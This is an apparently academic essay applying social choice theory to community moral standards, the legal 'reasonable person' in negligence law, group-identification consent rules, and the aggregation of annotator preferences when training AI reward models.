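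Miller considers strategyproofness mostly irrelevant in court, because residents do not report their standards to anyone. It matters more when legislators set a sentencing range, or when people rate an AI system's answers and know what their ratings are for. Even then, the assumption about preferences may be wrong. Miller says this assumption has not yet been shown to hold for legislators who delegate decisions to an agency.

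### What the line costs

Endpoint rules avoid the tolerant extreme by giving up full neutrality, and some also give up act-by-act unanimity. They let a community forbid acts that some of its members accept. The theorem does not determine p and q, so a community needs some other reason to choose among the n(n + 1)/2 endpoint rules. There are six for three people and 500,500 for a town of 1,000. Among the rules that treat both directions alike, the maximal rule is the most tolerant and the median rule the strictest.

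The greater limitation is that the acts must lie on a line. Speeds do, but affairs, gambling, pornography and spanking do not. Even political opinions have more than one dimension, although a single line from left to right may still explain something. Miller gives the example of a standard that covers both a driver's speed and training. Higher speeds require more training, but people disagree about how much more, and their standards can't be described as simply as standards for speed alone.

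The details of the line also matter. If people could permit everything, a rule that always permitted everything would satisfy the axioms. If the scale had only whole numbers, such as months in prison, the only relabellings that kept the order would be shifts. Weak neutrality would then be weak enough for a rule based on rounded averages to satisfy it.

### Thresholds that vary with severity

Where acts have no natural order, a community can still set a different quota for each. This gives up neutrality between acts on the grounds that some are worse than others. Dietrich and List show in their paper on quota rules that a rule must be a quota rule if it accepts every possible profile, satisfies anonymity and independence, never rejects a proposition because it gained support, and accepts each proposition for some profiles and rejects it for others. Each proposition may have its own quota.

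A town of 1,000 could therefore forbid torturing prisoners if 501 residents condemn it, and forbid rudeness to waiters only if 901 do. Once the thresholds are fixed, residents have no reason to lie if each wants the town's verdicts to be as close as possible to their own. Dietrich and List note that real organisations often vary the threshold, for example by requiring more votes for a constitutional amendment than for ordinary legislation.

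The rule against forbidding everything still limits the quotas. For k acts and n people, Dietrich and List's condition for consistency requires the quotas to add up to more than n(k − 1). Equivalently, the numbers of dissenters whom each ban may override must add up to less than n, which is 1,000 in the town. A quota of 501 allows the town to forbid an act against the wishes of 499 people. Two acts with that quota use up 998, so a third act with the same quota is impossible, however long the list. If three acts had a quota of 501 and forbidding any other act required unanimity, 333 residents could permit only the first of the three, 333 only the second and 334 only the third. Each of the three would then have at least 666 objectors and everyone would object to the other acts, so the town would forbid everything.

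A tier of protected acts removes this limit. If no number of objections can forbid criticism of the government, something always remains permitted, and the town may choose any quotas for the other acts. But the town then gives up the unanimity axiom as well as neutrality.

The other drawback is that someone must assign acts to tiers. When 600 residents condemn dancing, the town forbids it if it is in a tier with a quota of 501 and permits it if the quota is 901. For any act with between 501 and 900 objectors, whoever chooses the tier decides whether the act is forbidden.

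### Justifying the tiers

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a standard economic justification for a threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) describes the two kinds of costs they compare. External costs fall on people who oppose a policy that passes, and decision-making costs come from the effort of reaching an agreement. A higher threshold usually reduces external costs and increases decision-making costs, and the best threshold is the one with the lowest total.

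Suppose a group of 100 needs q votes to adopt a policy. External costs are 100 − q and decision-making costs are q²/100. The total is 76 at q = 40, 75 at q = 50 and 76 at q = 60, so a threshold of about half is best. If the policy would hurt its opponents twice as much, the total becomes 2(100 − q) + q²/100, which is 125 at q = 50 and 100 at q = 100, so the group should require unanimity. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* highlights such extreme cases, where unanimity or purely private choice is best, and cases where several thresholds are equally good.

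People seem able to reason this way in practice. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups in a laboratory choose their own voting rules. They report results consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's account.

For standards of conduct, though, the comparison omits the people who are harmed when a ban, such as one on torture, fails to pass. Counting their losses gives a reason to set a low quota for banning acts that do grave harm, and a high quota where the ban itself would do grave harm. Someone still has to estimate the harm, and neutrality was meant to keep such judgements of severity out of the rule.

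The residents could vote on which tier each act belongs in, but then the town needs a threshold for that vote. If a simple majority is enough, 501 residents who want to forbid dancing can first move it into the tier with a quota of 501. If moving an act takes 901 votes, the people who drew up the original tiers keep most of the power. It seems better to agree on a general test, such as whether an injury is permanent or whether the victim consented, before anyone knows which bans it will produce, and to let a separate body apply it. Residents who lose can then ask for reasons and check whether the body applied the same test to other acts. The choice of test is still a moral one, and a legislature can defend it openly more easily than a court that claims only to report what the community thinks.

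### A special say over one's own affairs

Unlike severity tiers, which separate acts by how bad they are, consent rules separate acts by whom they concern. These rules come from research on group identification, in which members of a society judge which of them belong to a certain group.

Kasher and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the problem to economics in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*. The answer can have legal effects, for example when a country offers citizenship to members of a people. Each person lists the members of society they consider Js, and a rule combines these lists into one. Under the liberal rule, a person is a J if and only if they consider themselves one. Kasher and Rubinstein prove that only this rule satisfies all five of their axioms. The decisive axiom is a "liberal principle": if anyone considers themselves a J, the society must have at least one J, and if anyone considers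 themselves a non-J, it must have at least one non-J.

Sung and Dimitrov later showed in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"* (2005) that three of the five axioms are enough. Miller, who also worked on this problem, identifies them as the liberal principle, a weak form of independence, and symmetry, which requires the same verdict on two people whose positions in the profile are alike.

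Kasher and Rubinstein warn that their theorem does not prove that people should define their own identity. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion can use the theorem to find the axiom they reject. Kasher and Rubinstein doubt, for instance, that fairness requires the liberal principle for membership of a profession.

Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, placed the liberal rule at one end of a range of rules with majority voting at the other. The version they published in 2003 has two quotas, s and t, which Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How Hard Is It to Control A Group?*, define as follows:

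- A person who considers themselves qualified is qualified if and only if at least s people, including that person, agree.
- A person who considers themselves unqualified is unqualified if and only if at least t people, including that person, agree.

For a society of five people, the quotas have these effects:

| Quotas | Someone who says "I qualify" | Someone who says "I do not qualify" |
|---|---|---|
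| s = 1, t = 1 (liberal rule) | always qualifies | never qualifies |
| s = 2, t = 2 | qualifies if one other person agrees | is excluded if one other person agrees |
| s = 3, t = 3 (majority rule) | qualifies if two others agree | is excluded if two others agree |
| s = 4, t = 1 | qualifies if three others agree | never qualifies |

The last line might suit driving licences, since it makes a licence hard to get and never gives one to a person who feels unfit to drive. Samet and Schmeidler give standing for political office as an intermediate case. Candidates cannot put themselves on the ballot alone, but in most democracies they need only a small group of supporters rather than a majority.

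The quotas must satisfy s + t ≤ n + 2. *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (2021) explains that this prevents people from gaining a status by denying that they deserve it. Suppose s and t are both 4 in the society of five, so their sum is 8, above the limit of 7. A woman who considers herself qualified and has two supporters is one short of the quota s. If she instead says she is unqualified, only three people hold that view, one short of the quota t, so the rule declares her qualified.

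### What consent rules give up

Suppose Ann and Ben must decide who may read a novel. Ann thinks both may, and Ben thinks neither may. Under the liberal rule, Ann may read it and Ben may not. If they exchanged standards, Ben could read it and Ann could not, so the rule is not anonymous. It also breaks neutrality between acts. Swapping "Ann reads the novel" and "Ben reads the novel" leaves both standards unchanged, so neutrality requires the same verdict on both acts, but the rule permits only the first.

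The rule does satisfy a weaker condition, which Samet and Schmeidler call symmetry: if people exchange names, both as judges and as the persons judged, their verdicts are exchanged in the same way. Samet and Schmeidler prove that the rules satisfying symmetry, independence, responsiveness and a form of neutrality between verdicts are exactly the consent rules in which s = t. If either anonymity or neutrality between acts is also required, only majority rule remains when the number of people is odd, and no rule remains when it is even. Among the consent rules with s = t, the highest possible quota for an even number of people lets a majority of the others decide, whatever the person's opinion of themselves.

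A consent rule can also forbid everything. If each resident condemns their own gambling but tolerates a neighbour's, the liberal rule forbids all of them to gamble. This seems harmless, because nobody loses a freedom they think they should have. Requiring that some people qualify and some do not is much more damaging. Kasher and Rubinstein show that if each person's list of who qualifies and the final list must both meet this requirement, and the verdict on each person depends only on opinions about that person, then the only rules that respect unanimous opinions are dictatorships.

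The liberal rule also has an advantage when questions are linked. Suppose Ann thinks Cara is fit to drive a car but not a motorcycle, Ben thinks the reverse, and Cara thinks she is fit to drive both. Majority rule would find Cara fit to drive each vehicle but not both, since only she thinks she is fit for both. If her own opinion decides, the three verdicts are consistent. Miller's thesis generalises this to rules that must give the same list whether they combine opinions about "A and B" directly or combine the separate lists for A and B, and likewise for "A or B". Under such a rule, one individual's opinion must decide whether a given person is on the list. If the rule may not depend on people's names, that opinion must be the person's own.

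An official also cannot manipulate the liberal rule by choosing who takes part. Yang and Dimitrov prove that adding, removing or regrouping other people cannot make anyone qualified under this rule. With higher quotas, at least one of these methods can succeed.

The liberal rule can still produce results that nobody wants. In an example from Samet and Schmeidler, Ann most wants Ben to read the novel, for the sake of his education, while Ben most wants Ann not to read it, for the sake of her morals. The rule lets Ann read it and forbids Ben to, but both would prefer the reverse. This result violates the Pareto principle, but not act-by-act unanimity, because Ann and Ben disagree about whether each act is acceptable. Samet and Schmeidler show that the conflict disappears if everyone cares first about their own conduct and only then about other people's.

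The hardest part of applying a consent rule is deciding which acts concern only one person. Reading a novel is a fairly clear case. Samet and Schmeidler observe that Ann's reading cannot become Ben's, whereas her apple could, so linking property to its owner already needs an argument. Many disputed acts concern at least two people. When Ann plays the drums at night, the liberal rule lets her decide if the act is described as "Ann plays the drums", but lets Ben decide if it is described as "Ben has to listen to drums".

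## Can a legal standard be read off from what people think?

Endpoint rules, severity tiers and consent rules let a community forbid acts that some of its members accept, but each gives up part of the original axioms. Miller and Perry reach a more radical conclusion about negligence law, where a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have. They argue that the law cannot derive the reasonable person's conduct from real people's opinions or habits.

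### Rubinstein's reasonable man

The economist Ariel Rubinstein asked in *The Reasonable Man* (1983) whether people's actual views determine what a reasonable man would do. According to Miller's summary, dictatorship is the only method of deriving the reasonable man from people's views that satisfies several attractive conditions.

A later theorem by Rubinstein and Peter Fishburn, from which Kasher and Rubinstein took their result about dictatorships, shows how a few conditions can lead to a dictator. Applied to conduct, it needs at least three acts and three assumptions:

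- Each person forbids at least one act and permits at least one, and so does the community.
- The community forbids what everyone forbids and permits what everyone permits.
- The verdict on an act depends only on who forbids it.

These assumptions don't require people or acts to be treated equally. To see why only a dictatorship satisfies them, we can say that a group prevails on an act if the community forbids the act when everyone in the group forbids it and no one else does.

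1. Suppose a group forbids x but not y, and everyone else forbids y but not x. If everyone forbids all the other acts, the community must permit x or y, or it would forbid everything. If everyone permits all the other acts, the community must forbid x or y. The verdicts on x and y are the same in both cases, so the community forbids exactly one of them. Either the group prevails on x or everyone else prevails on y, but not both.
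2. The same is true of any other pair of acts. If the group prevails on x, everyone else fails on z, and so the group prevails on y as well. A group therefore prevails on every act or on none, and if it fails, the people outside it prevail.
3. Suppose groups A and B both prevail. Let A forbid x, let B forbid y, let everyone who is not in both groups forbid z, and let everyone forbid any other acts. Each person still permits something. The community forbids everything except perhaps z, so it must permit z. By step 2, the people who belong to both A and B prevail.
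4. By repeating step 3, we find that the people who belong to every prevailing group also prevail. There is at least one such person, because the community permits what nobody forbids. A group without this person always fails, so by step 2 a group with this person always prevails. This person is a dictator.

In Miller's model, people and communities may permit everything. A rule that forbids something only when everyone would forbid it then satisfies the remaining conditions without a dictator. To apply the model to negligence, Miller replaces works with ways of acting and gives each person a separate standard for each set of circumstances. For example, driving at 50 km/h may be careful on a dry road but careless on ice.

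### The case against empirical definitions

Miller and Perry distinguish normative from positive definitions of the reasonable person. A normative definition starts from an ethical commitment, such as maximising welfare, equal freedom or an ethic of care. A positive definition starts from "an empirically observed practice or perception". They call positive definitions "logically unacceptable", while normative ones "merely raise partially surmountable practical problems". *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) quotes their view that knowing the reasonable person from familiarity with society, as some judges and jurors claim to do, "is not merely difficult or impractical; it is impossible".

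Miller notes that their article applies the model of community standards to negligence. With that model, the argument runs as follows:

1. A definition of reasonable conduct is either normative or positive.
2. People differ, so a positive definition needs an aggregation rule.
3. An acceptable rule must "preserve unanimous agreements" and "become more permissive when all individuals become more permissive". It must also not discriminate in advance between individuals or between acts.
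4. Only unanimity-to-forbid, or a rule very close to it, meets these four requirements.
5. Under that rule, hardly any conduct is unreasonable, so negligence law could not work.
6. Positive definitions therefore fail, and only normative ones remain.

Step 4 is Miller's theorem, but the other steps are open to dispute. In a thesis three years earlier, Miller had been more cautious about where the theorem leads, concluding that if obscenity law does not use unanimity-to-forbid, it can either break one of the axioms or stop basing the legal standard on people's judgements. Miller saw nothing inherently wrong with the second option, but thought it would completely change the Supreme Court's approach. For negligence, Miller and Perry reject any standard that depends on people's judgements.

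### Is unanimity unworkable?

Miller's working paper on the reasonable man presents unanimity as an answer to Rubinstein rather than as a reason to give up. It interprets the rule as requiring a jury to agree unanimously before finding a defendant liable. According to Miller's thesis, federal courts and 27 of the 50 states already required this in civil cases in 2009. If a jury were a perfectly representative sample of the community, its unanimous verdict would match unanimity-to-forbid.

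Twelve people can't represent every opinion in a large town, however. Suppose a clerk draws 12 jurors at random and each votes according to their own standard:

| Share of the town that considers the conduct careless | Chance that all 12 jurors do | Verdict under unanimity-to-forbid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | not careless |
| 90% | 28% | not careless |
| 95% | 54% | not careless |
| 99% | 89% | not careless |

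A unanimous jury is thus much stricter on defendants than a unanimous town, and less predictable. When 95% of residents condemn what a driver did, the chance that a jury finds the driver liable is close to one half. Real jurors also discuss the case and may change their minds. If they still disagree, the judge usually declares a mistrial, and the plaintiff can try again.

Requiring unanimity across a whole community has the further problem, which Miller's thesis discusses for obscenity, that the defendant may be a member of the community. A driver who honestly thinks he drove carefully could then prevent his own liability. Devlin's solution was to let the court infer what the defendant would believe if he were reasonable and had thought about the act. In a negligence case this would be circular, because the court would need to know what is reasonable before it could count the defendant's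 opinion. Step 5 is therefore sound if the rule covers everyone in the community, but it does not show that unanimous juries are unworkable.

### Careless acts can be compared

Neutrality, the requirement not to discriminate between acts, is harder to defend for negligence than for obscenity. Miller defends it on the grounds that there is no objective way to compare works. But anyone can compare bald tyres with slightly worn ones, or a low fence round a swimming pool with a high one. Accident records show how much risk a precaution removes, and shops list its price.

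In a case about a single precaution, the possible amounts of care can often be ordered from least to most. Many disputes are of this kind, since cost-benefit analysis in negligence usually concerns a specific precaution that the defendant did not take (Jaeger 2025, *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*). When conduct can be ordered this way, Miller's later axioms allow the median rule, which Miller calls "a form of majoritarianism". A court that took the median of residents' views on a safe speed would be using a positive definition that is logically acceptable under these axioms.

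This reply does not work for positive definitions of care in general, because conduct that varies in several ways at once, such as a driver's speed and tyres, does not lie on a single line. But everyone still accepts some comparisons. If two drivers have the same tyres and visibility, the faster one takes the greater risk. A rule that uses such comparisons violates full neutrality without deciding any real dispute.

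### One act that everyone accepts

Miller's proof uses communities in which each person permits only one act, and no two people permit the same one. Majority rule still works for negligence if there is one act that everyone permits, even if people are not tolerant in general.

Suppose a driver wants to turn across a busy road, and all residents agree that waiting for a large gap in the traffic is careful. However they disagree about the other acts, majority rule always permits at least one act, because nobody forbids waiting. It also preserves unanimous agreement, treats all people alike and all acts alike, and never becomes stricter when people become more tolerant.

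Miller could object that this gives waiting a special status, like the Bible in the "Bible-majority rule". But that rule would permit the Bible even if everyone condemned it, whereas waiting is permitted here only because the residents permit it. Miller's model already excludes anyone who condemns every possible act, and excluding someone who considers it careless to wait for a gap does not seem much more demanding.

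Some situations have no such act. An ambulance driver with a bleeding patient takes one risk by waiting and another by pulling out. If there are three or more dangerous options and no safe one, each could have a majority against it. The theorem is therefore a more serious problem for emergencies than for everyday driving, where a cautious option nearly always exists.

### Do normative definitions escape?

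Miller and Perry do not endorse a particular normative definition, so someone still has to choose one. The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person* that the law does not choose one. He defines the reasonable person as the justified person, who acts for reasons that no stronger reason defeats. This definition is normative but "neither Kantian nor Benthamite", and it leaves open which reasons count. Gardner says the law uses the reasonable person to "pass the buck" to whoever decides the case.

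The resulting standard is only as good as that person's views. Gardner cites the legal scholar Mayo Moran, who found that courts often excused boys for giving in to the temptation to play somewhere dangerous, but routinely rejected the claims of girls who had done something less risky. If 12 jurors decide instead, they may have 12 different views of what justifies a risk, so a court using an open normative definition like this one still needs a way to combine their verdicts.

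A legislature could avoid this by choosing one theory for everyone. The best-known candidate is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. It compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the harm it would be expected to prevent, which is the increase in the probability of harm without the precaution (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L). Failing to take the precaution is unreasonable if

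B < P × L.

Suppose a fence round a pond would cost its owner 500 dollars a year and remove a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 that a child is badly injured. If we value the injury at 300,000 dollars, the expected harm is 300 dollars a year and the owner may leave the pond open. At 800,000 dollars, it rises to 800 and the owner must build the fence. People disagree about how bad such an injury is, so a court that applies the formula must either impose somebody's valuation or combine several. Combining them is easier than in Miller's model, because a court can average sums of money or take their median. This fits Miller and Perry's description of the difficulties as practical and partly surmountable.

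The formula also breaks the axioms that Miller and Perry use against positive definitions. It treats acts differently in advance because of their costs and risks, and its result can contradict a town's unanimous judgement. Miller and Perry can reply that the axioms apply only to rules that claim to derive a standard from people's judgements. That seems right, but it weakens their conclusion. The theorem then shows only that a rule which is fair to a divided community in all four respects will forbid almost nothing, not that a standard which represents the community imperfectly is worse than one which is not meant to represent it.

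### What people think and what is right

Many critics of positive definitions object, without needing a theorem, that facts about what people do or believe cannot by themselves establish what they ought to do. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) quotes the legal scholar Peter Westen: "Average is not the same as right or appropriate."

This objection applies even when opinions are easy to combine. Suppose every boat owner in a harbour leaves the life jackets ashore, and all the residents think this is fine. Under the unanimity axiom, the conduct is acceptable. A court could still find the owners careless, because life jackets are cheap and people drown without them.

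A legislature may have a moral reason to hold people to their own community's standards, for instance that people can know those standards in advance and rely on them. That reason answers Westen's objection, because it justifies the step from what people think to what the law should require. But if the community is divided, the court still needs a rule for combining its members' views, and Miller's theorem still limits the choice of rule.

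If "reasonable" meant "right", Miller and Perry's conclusion would follow from Westen's objection without the axioms. The axioms matter if "reasonable" means what the community accepts, because Westen's objection then does not apply.

Facts about other people can also matter within a normative theory, which casts doubt on the sharp division in step 1. The theoretical paper *Reasonableness* gives an economic reason for this. In its model, two people work towards a common goal, each knows only how burdensome effort is for themselves, and one person's effort is wasted if the other does too little. It therefore helps if both know how much effort to expect from each other. The same may be true of two drivers at a junction, where someone who brakes much earlier than others expect can cause an accident. This reason supports following a common practice, but not necessarily one that represents people's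 preferences, since everyone can drive safely on the right even if most would have preferred the left.

### How people judge what is reasonable

Jurors usually decide whether a defendant acted reasonably, so it matters how ordinary people understand the word. Kevin Tobia ran three experiments in which participants judged quantities that matter in law. Participants' estimates of the reasonable amount tended to lie between their estimates of the average amount and the ideal amount:

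| | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a criminal trial | 17 weeks | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Period in which a customer can return a product | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |

Tobia found the same pattern for loan interest rates, lawyers' fees, the time allowed for accepting a contract offer, and the number of loud events a year at a football field near houses. The average and the ideal together predicted what people called reasonable better than either did alone. For the refund period, the reasonable figure lies halfway between the average and the ideal. For the trial delay, it lies 30% of the way from the ideal to the average.

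These are mean answers, which do not show how any individual thinks. If 30% of participants had answered 17 weeks and 70% had answered 7, the mean would also be 10, although nobody had combined the ideal with the average. Participants may also be wrong about the average delay. A juror who places the reasonable delay 30% of the way from the ideal to the average, and overestimates the average by ten weeks, will accept a delay three weeks too long. Evidence about actual delays could correct that mistake.

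Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 2,351 participants in countries including Brazil, Colombia and Germany. They argue that reasonableness has a common conceptual core across at least some languages and cultures. People who share a concept may still apply it differently, because customs and ideals vary. Two jurors who blend the average and the ideal in the same proportions will disagree about a trial delay if only one of them thinks the ideal is no delay.

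Christopher Jaeger, a lawyer and psychologist, tested the economic account more directly. In his four experiments, published in 2021, judgements of reasonableness consistently depended on what participants learned about other people's behaviour, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. The first two experiments compared the empirical and economic accounts. The other two tested whether people have an average or an aspirational standard in mind, and the results suggested that people use both, depending on the context.

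Jaeger's five newer experiments revise the finding about costs. The 1,046 participants read simple negligence cases that described B, P and L in plain language. They judged conduct more unreasonable when B was less than P × L, as the Hand formula predicts. But they also judged it more unreasonable as the risk increased, especially the probability of harm, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost.

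For example, suppose one company could spend $100 to remove a 1% chance of $5,000 in damage, and another could spend $1,000 to remove a 10% chance of the same damage. In both cases the precaution costs twice the expected harm, so under the formula neither company has to take it. Jaeger's results suggest people would judge the second company more harshly. This fits a Kantian view of negligence, in which it is wrong to impose a significant risk on others without their consent, even if avoiding it would be expensive.

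Neither set of experiments refutes Miller and Perry, because their claim is about how the law should define reasonableness. Jurors can consider how other people behave even if there is no collective standard for them to discover. An argument that the law should follow ordinary judgement needs a further premise. Tobia offers several, including that the phrase "reasonable person" originally combined what is common with what is good, and that a blended standard suits more areas of law than a purely statistical or purely prescriptive one. The historical premise explains what lawmakers meant, but it gives someone who thinks they chose badly no reason to keep their standard.

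The experiments do help show how easily the law could adopt a purely normative definition. Jaeger argued in 2021 that even a partly economic standard would probably require substantial changes to negligence law. Clearer instructions to jurors might not be enough, because in the later experiments the probability of harm still had its extra influence even when Jaeger told participants exactly what the cost-benefit analysis recommended.

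## Do reward models trained on human feedback satisfy the axioms?

Courts seldom ask residents for their judgements, so jurors have to guess them. AI developers, by contrast, ask people, called annotators, to compare responses that an AI system might give to a user's request (the prompt), so the acts being judged are now responses. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a single function that scores all possible responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators really disagree, training a reward model means aggregating their preferences, even if the developer thinks of it as statistics.

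### From comparisons to behaviour

An annotator usually sees two responses to a prompt and chooses the better one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that someone may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident that it is better than another. Developers use these choices to shape the model's behaviour in three steps.

1. The reward model gives each response y a number r(y), its reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y to z depends only on the difference between their rewards: P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.
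2. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which adds up log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all comparisons. A comparison adds almost nothing if the chosen response has a much higher reward, and a lot if the rejected one does.
3. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr(y)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

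### Reward learning as a voting rule

To see which aggregation rule this is, suppose that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and that each response can have any reward.

1. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. This means that for every response y, the average share of annotators who prefer y to another response equals the average share that the model predicts.
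2. The actual average is y's Borda score, after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. It ranks responses in the same order as giving points for each place in a ranking.
3. If we count y against itself as half a win, the predicted average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

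The Borda winner need not be the majority's choice. Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague, and five annotators rank three responses:

| | A: writes the joke | B: writes a milder joke | C: declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | first | second | third |
| Two annotators | third | first | second |
| Share who prefer it to each of the others | 60%, 60% | 40%, 100% | 40%, 0% |
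| Borda score (average share) | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Reward after training | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Three of the five annotators prefer A to both alternatives, but B gets the highest reward. The trained model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. One set of rewards has to fit all three pairs, and B's reward is raised because all five annotators prefer B to C. If the system originally gave the three responses equally often, it now gives B 51% of the time when β = 1, and more than 95% of the time when β = 10.

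This is not obviously a bad result, since nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and mention the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. Choosing the rule by accident seems harder to defend. In a step that looks like data cleaning, many developers first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, and treat the rest as noise. Training then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule, so the winner changes from B to A.

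### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

With unrestricted rewards, the reward model always ranks y above z if every annotator does. Any annotator who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to it, so y does at least as well as z against every third response. Since y also wins every comparison with z, it has the higher Borda score.

Real reward models must also score responses that nobody has compared, so they cannot set each response's reward independently. They calculate rewards from features, the numbers a language model uses to represent a text. The simplest kind is a linear reward, a weighted sum of features in which training adjusts only the weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that a linear reward can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

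Their example has three very different responses, each with a near-copy. Here the two features are length and accuracy, measured relative to response c. Two thirds of the annotators value both equally, and the other third only want short responses. (The original figures did not make the preference unanimous, so these follow a correction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).)

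| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because it is more accurate and the minority because it is shorter. But minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives length a weight of about 0.46 and accuracy a weight of only about 0.02. The model therefore ranks c above c′, with a reward of 0 for c and about −0.004 for c′.

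This happens because of the large differences between a, b and c. Annotators split two to one on each of these pairs, and the best-fitting rewards put b almost exactly halfway between a and c. The lengths 2, 1 and 0 are already evenly spaced, so accuracy gets almost no weight. The model therefore lowers the reward of c′ for being shorter and adds hardly anything for its greater accuracy. A linear reward cannot correct this one pair without affecting the others, though unrestricted rewards could.

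Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with every loss function in a broad convex class. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that it can also occur with more flexible models, including polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their polynomial example needs eight responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough model can therefore respect unanimity on any given list of responses, but a language model can always write more. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

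Thousands of annotators rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which favours one response in a pair. If the axiom fails in that case, a response can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

### Three repairs

Hollender and Kraiczy's solution is to change the data. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. If comparisons cover all directions equally and have the same length, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, provided that at least two voters have different views. With such data, and for weights of a given overall size, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between the model's weights and the voter's own. If the model ranks a pair against everyone's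 wishes, turning its weights towards the response they all prefer reduces this angle for every voter and lowers every loss, so the original weights were not the best.

Covering all directions is not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering hundreds of dimensions evenly may require many new comparisons. Doing both still does not make the model follow majorities.

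Ge and colleagues change the rule instead. Their rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. It also follows the majority on every pair when some linear reward can do so. In simulations of their example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found that this rule never reversed the unanimous preference. But with enough data, both this rule and Bradley–Terry training ranked first a response worth −2 to the minority, so the new rule did not help the people who were worst off.

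That rule assumes that a linear reward can express each annotator's ranking, which may be false. If three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward based on length must rank the medium one second, even if everyone likes it best. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) therefore allows a separate correction, called slack, to each response's reward. It looks for the smallest total slack that lets the rewards respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles permit. For example, giving length a weight of 1 and adding slightly more than 1 to the medium response's reward ranks that response first and the long one second.

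The corrections exist only for responses on the list, so a developer can use only the linear part on new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues' second method also penalises the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong. They tested both methods on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation, in which groups of five people had each ranked four AI-written statements. Using 500 questions and 768 features, they counted how often the linear part alone reversed the group's preference:

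| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest slack | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Slack with a penalty for wrong comparisons | 0.4% | 1.7% |

So training does reverse unanimous preferences in real data, but it overrules majorities much more often. Some of the majority reversals would probably occur even with unrestricted rewards, because Borda can overrule a majority, as in the joke example. The percentages are for the pairs used for fitting, and new statements could give different results.

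### One comparison, one vote

The Bradley–Terry loss does not use annotators' names, and Halpern and colleagues write that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable. If everyone compares the same pairs, the rule is anonymous. But annotators often make different numbers of comparisons, and the loss gives more weight to those who make more. Suppose Ann compares 300 pairs of frank and cautious responses and always chooses the frank one, while Ben and Cara compare 100 pairs each and always choose the cautious one. Frank responses win by 300 to 200. If Ann and Ben exchanged opinions, cautious responses would win by 400 to 100, so the rule violates anonymity. Dividing each comparison's weight by the total number of comparisons its annotator made would solve this problem.

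Giving each annotator equal weight does not make the annotators representative of the people who will use the system. If the developer knows which groups are underrepresented, it can give their answers more weight, as a pollster does when a survey reaches too few young adults, but weighting cannot supply the views of a group with no annotators.

Pooling also discards more information than anonymity requires, because it does not preserve which judgements came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues give the example of two responses that each win half the time. Everyone may be indifferent between them, or half the population may strongly prefer one and half the other. A developer who wanted to avoid polarising responses would need to know which is the case. Under mild assumptions, this can be determined from two comparisons per person, but not from one.

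### Near-copies and the choice of features

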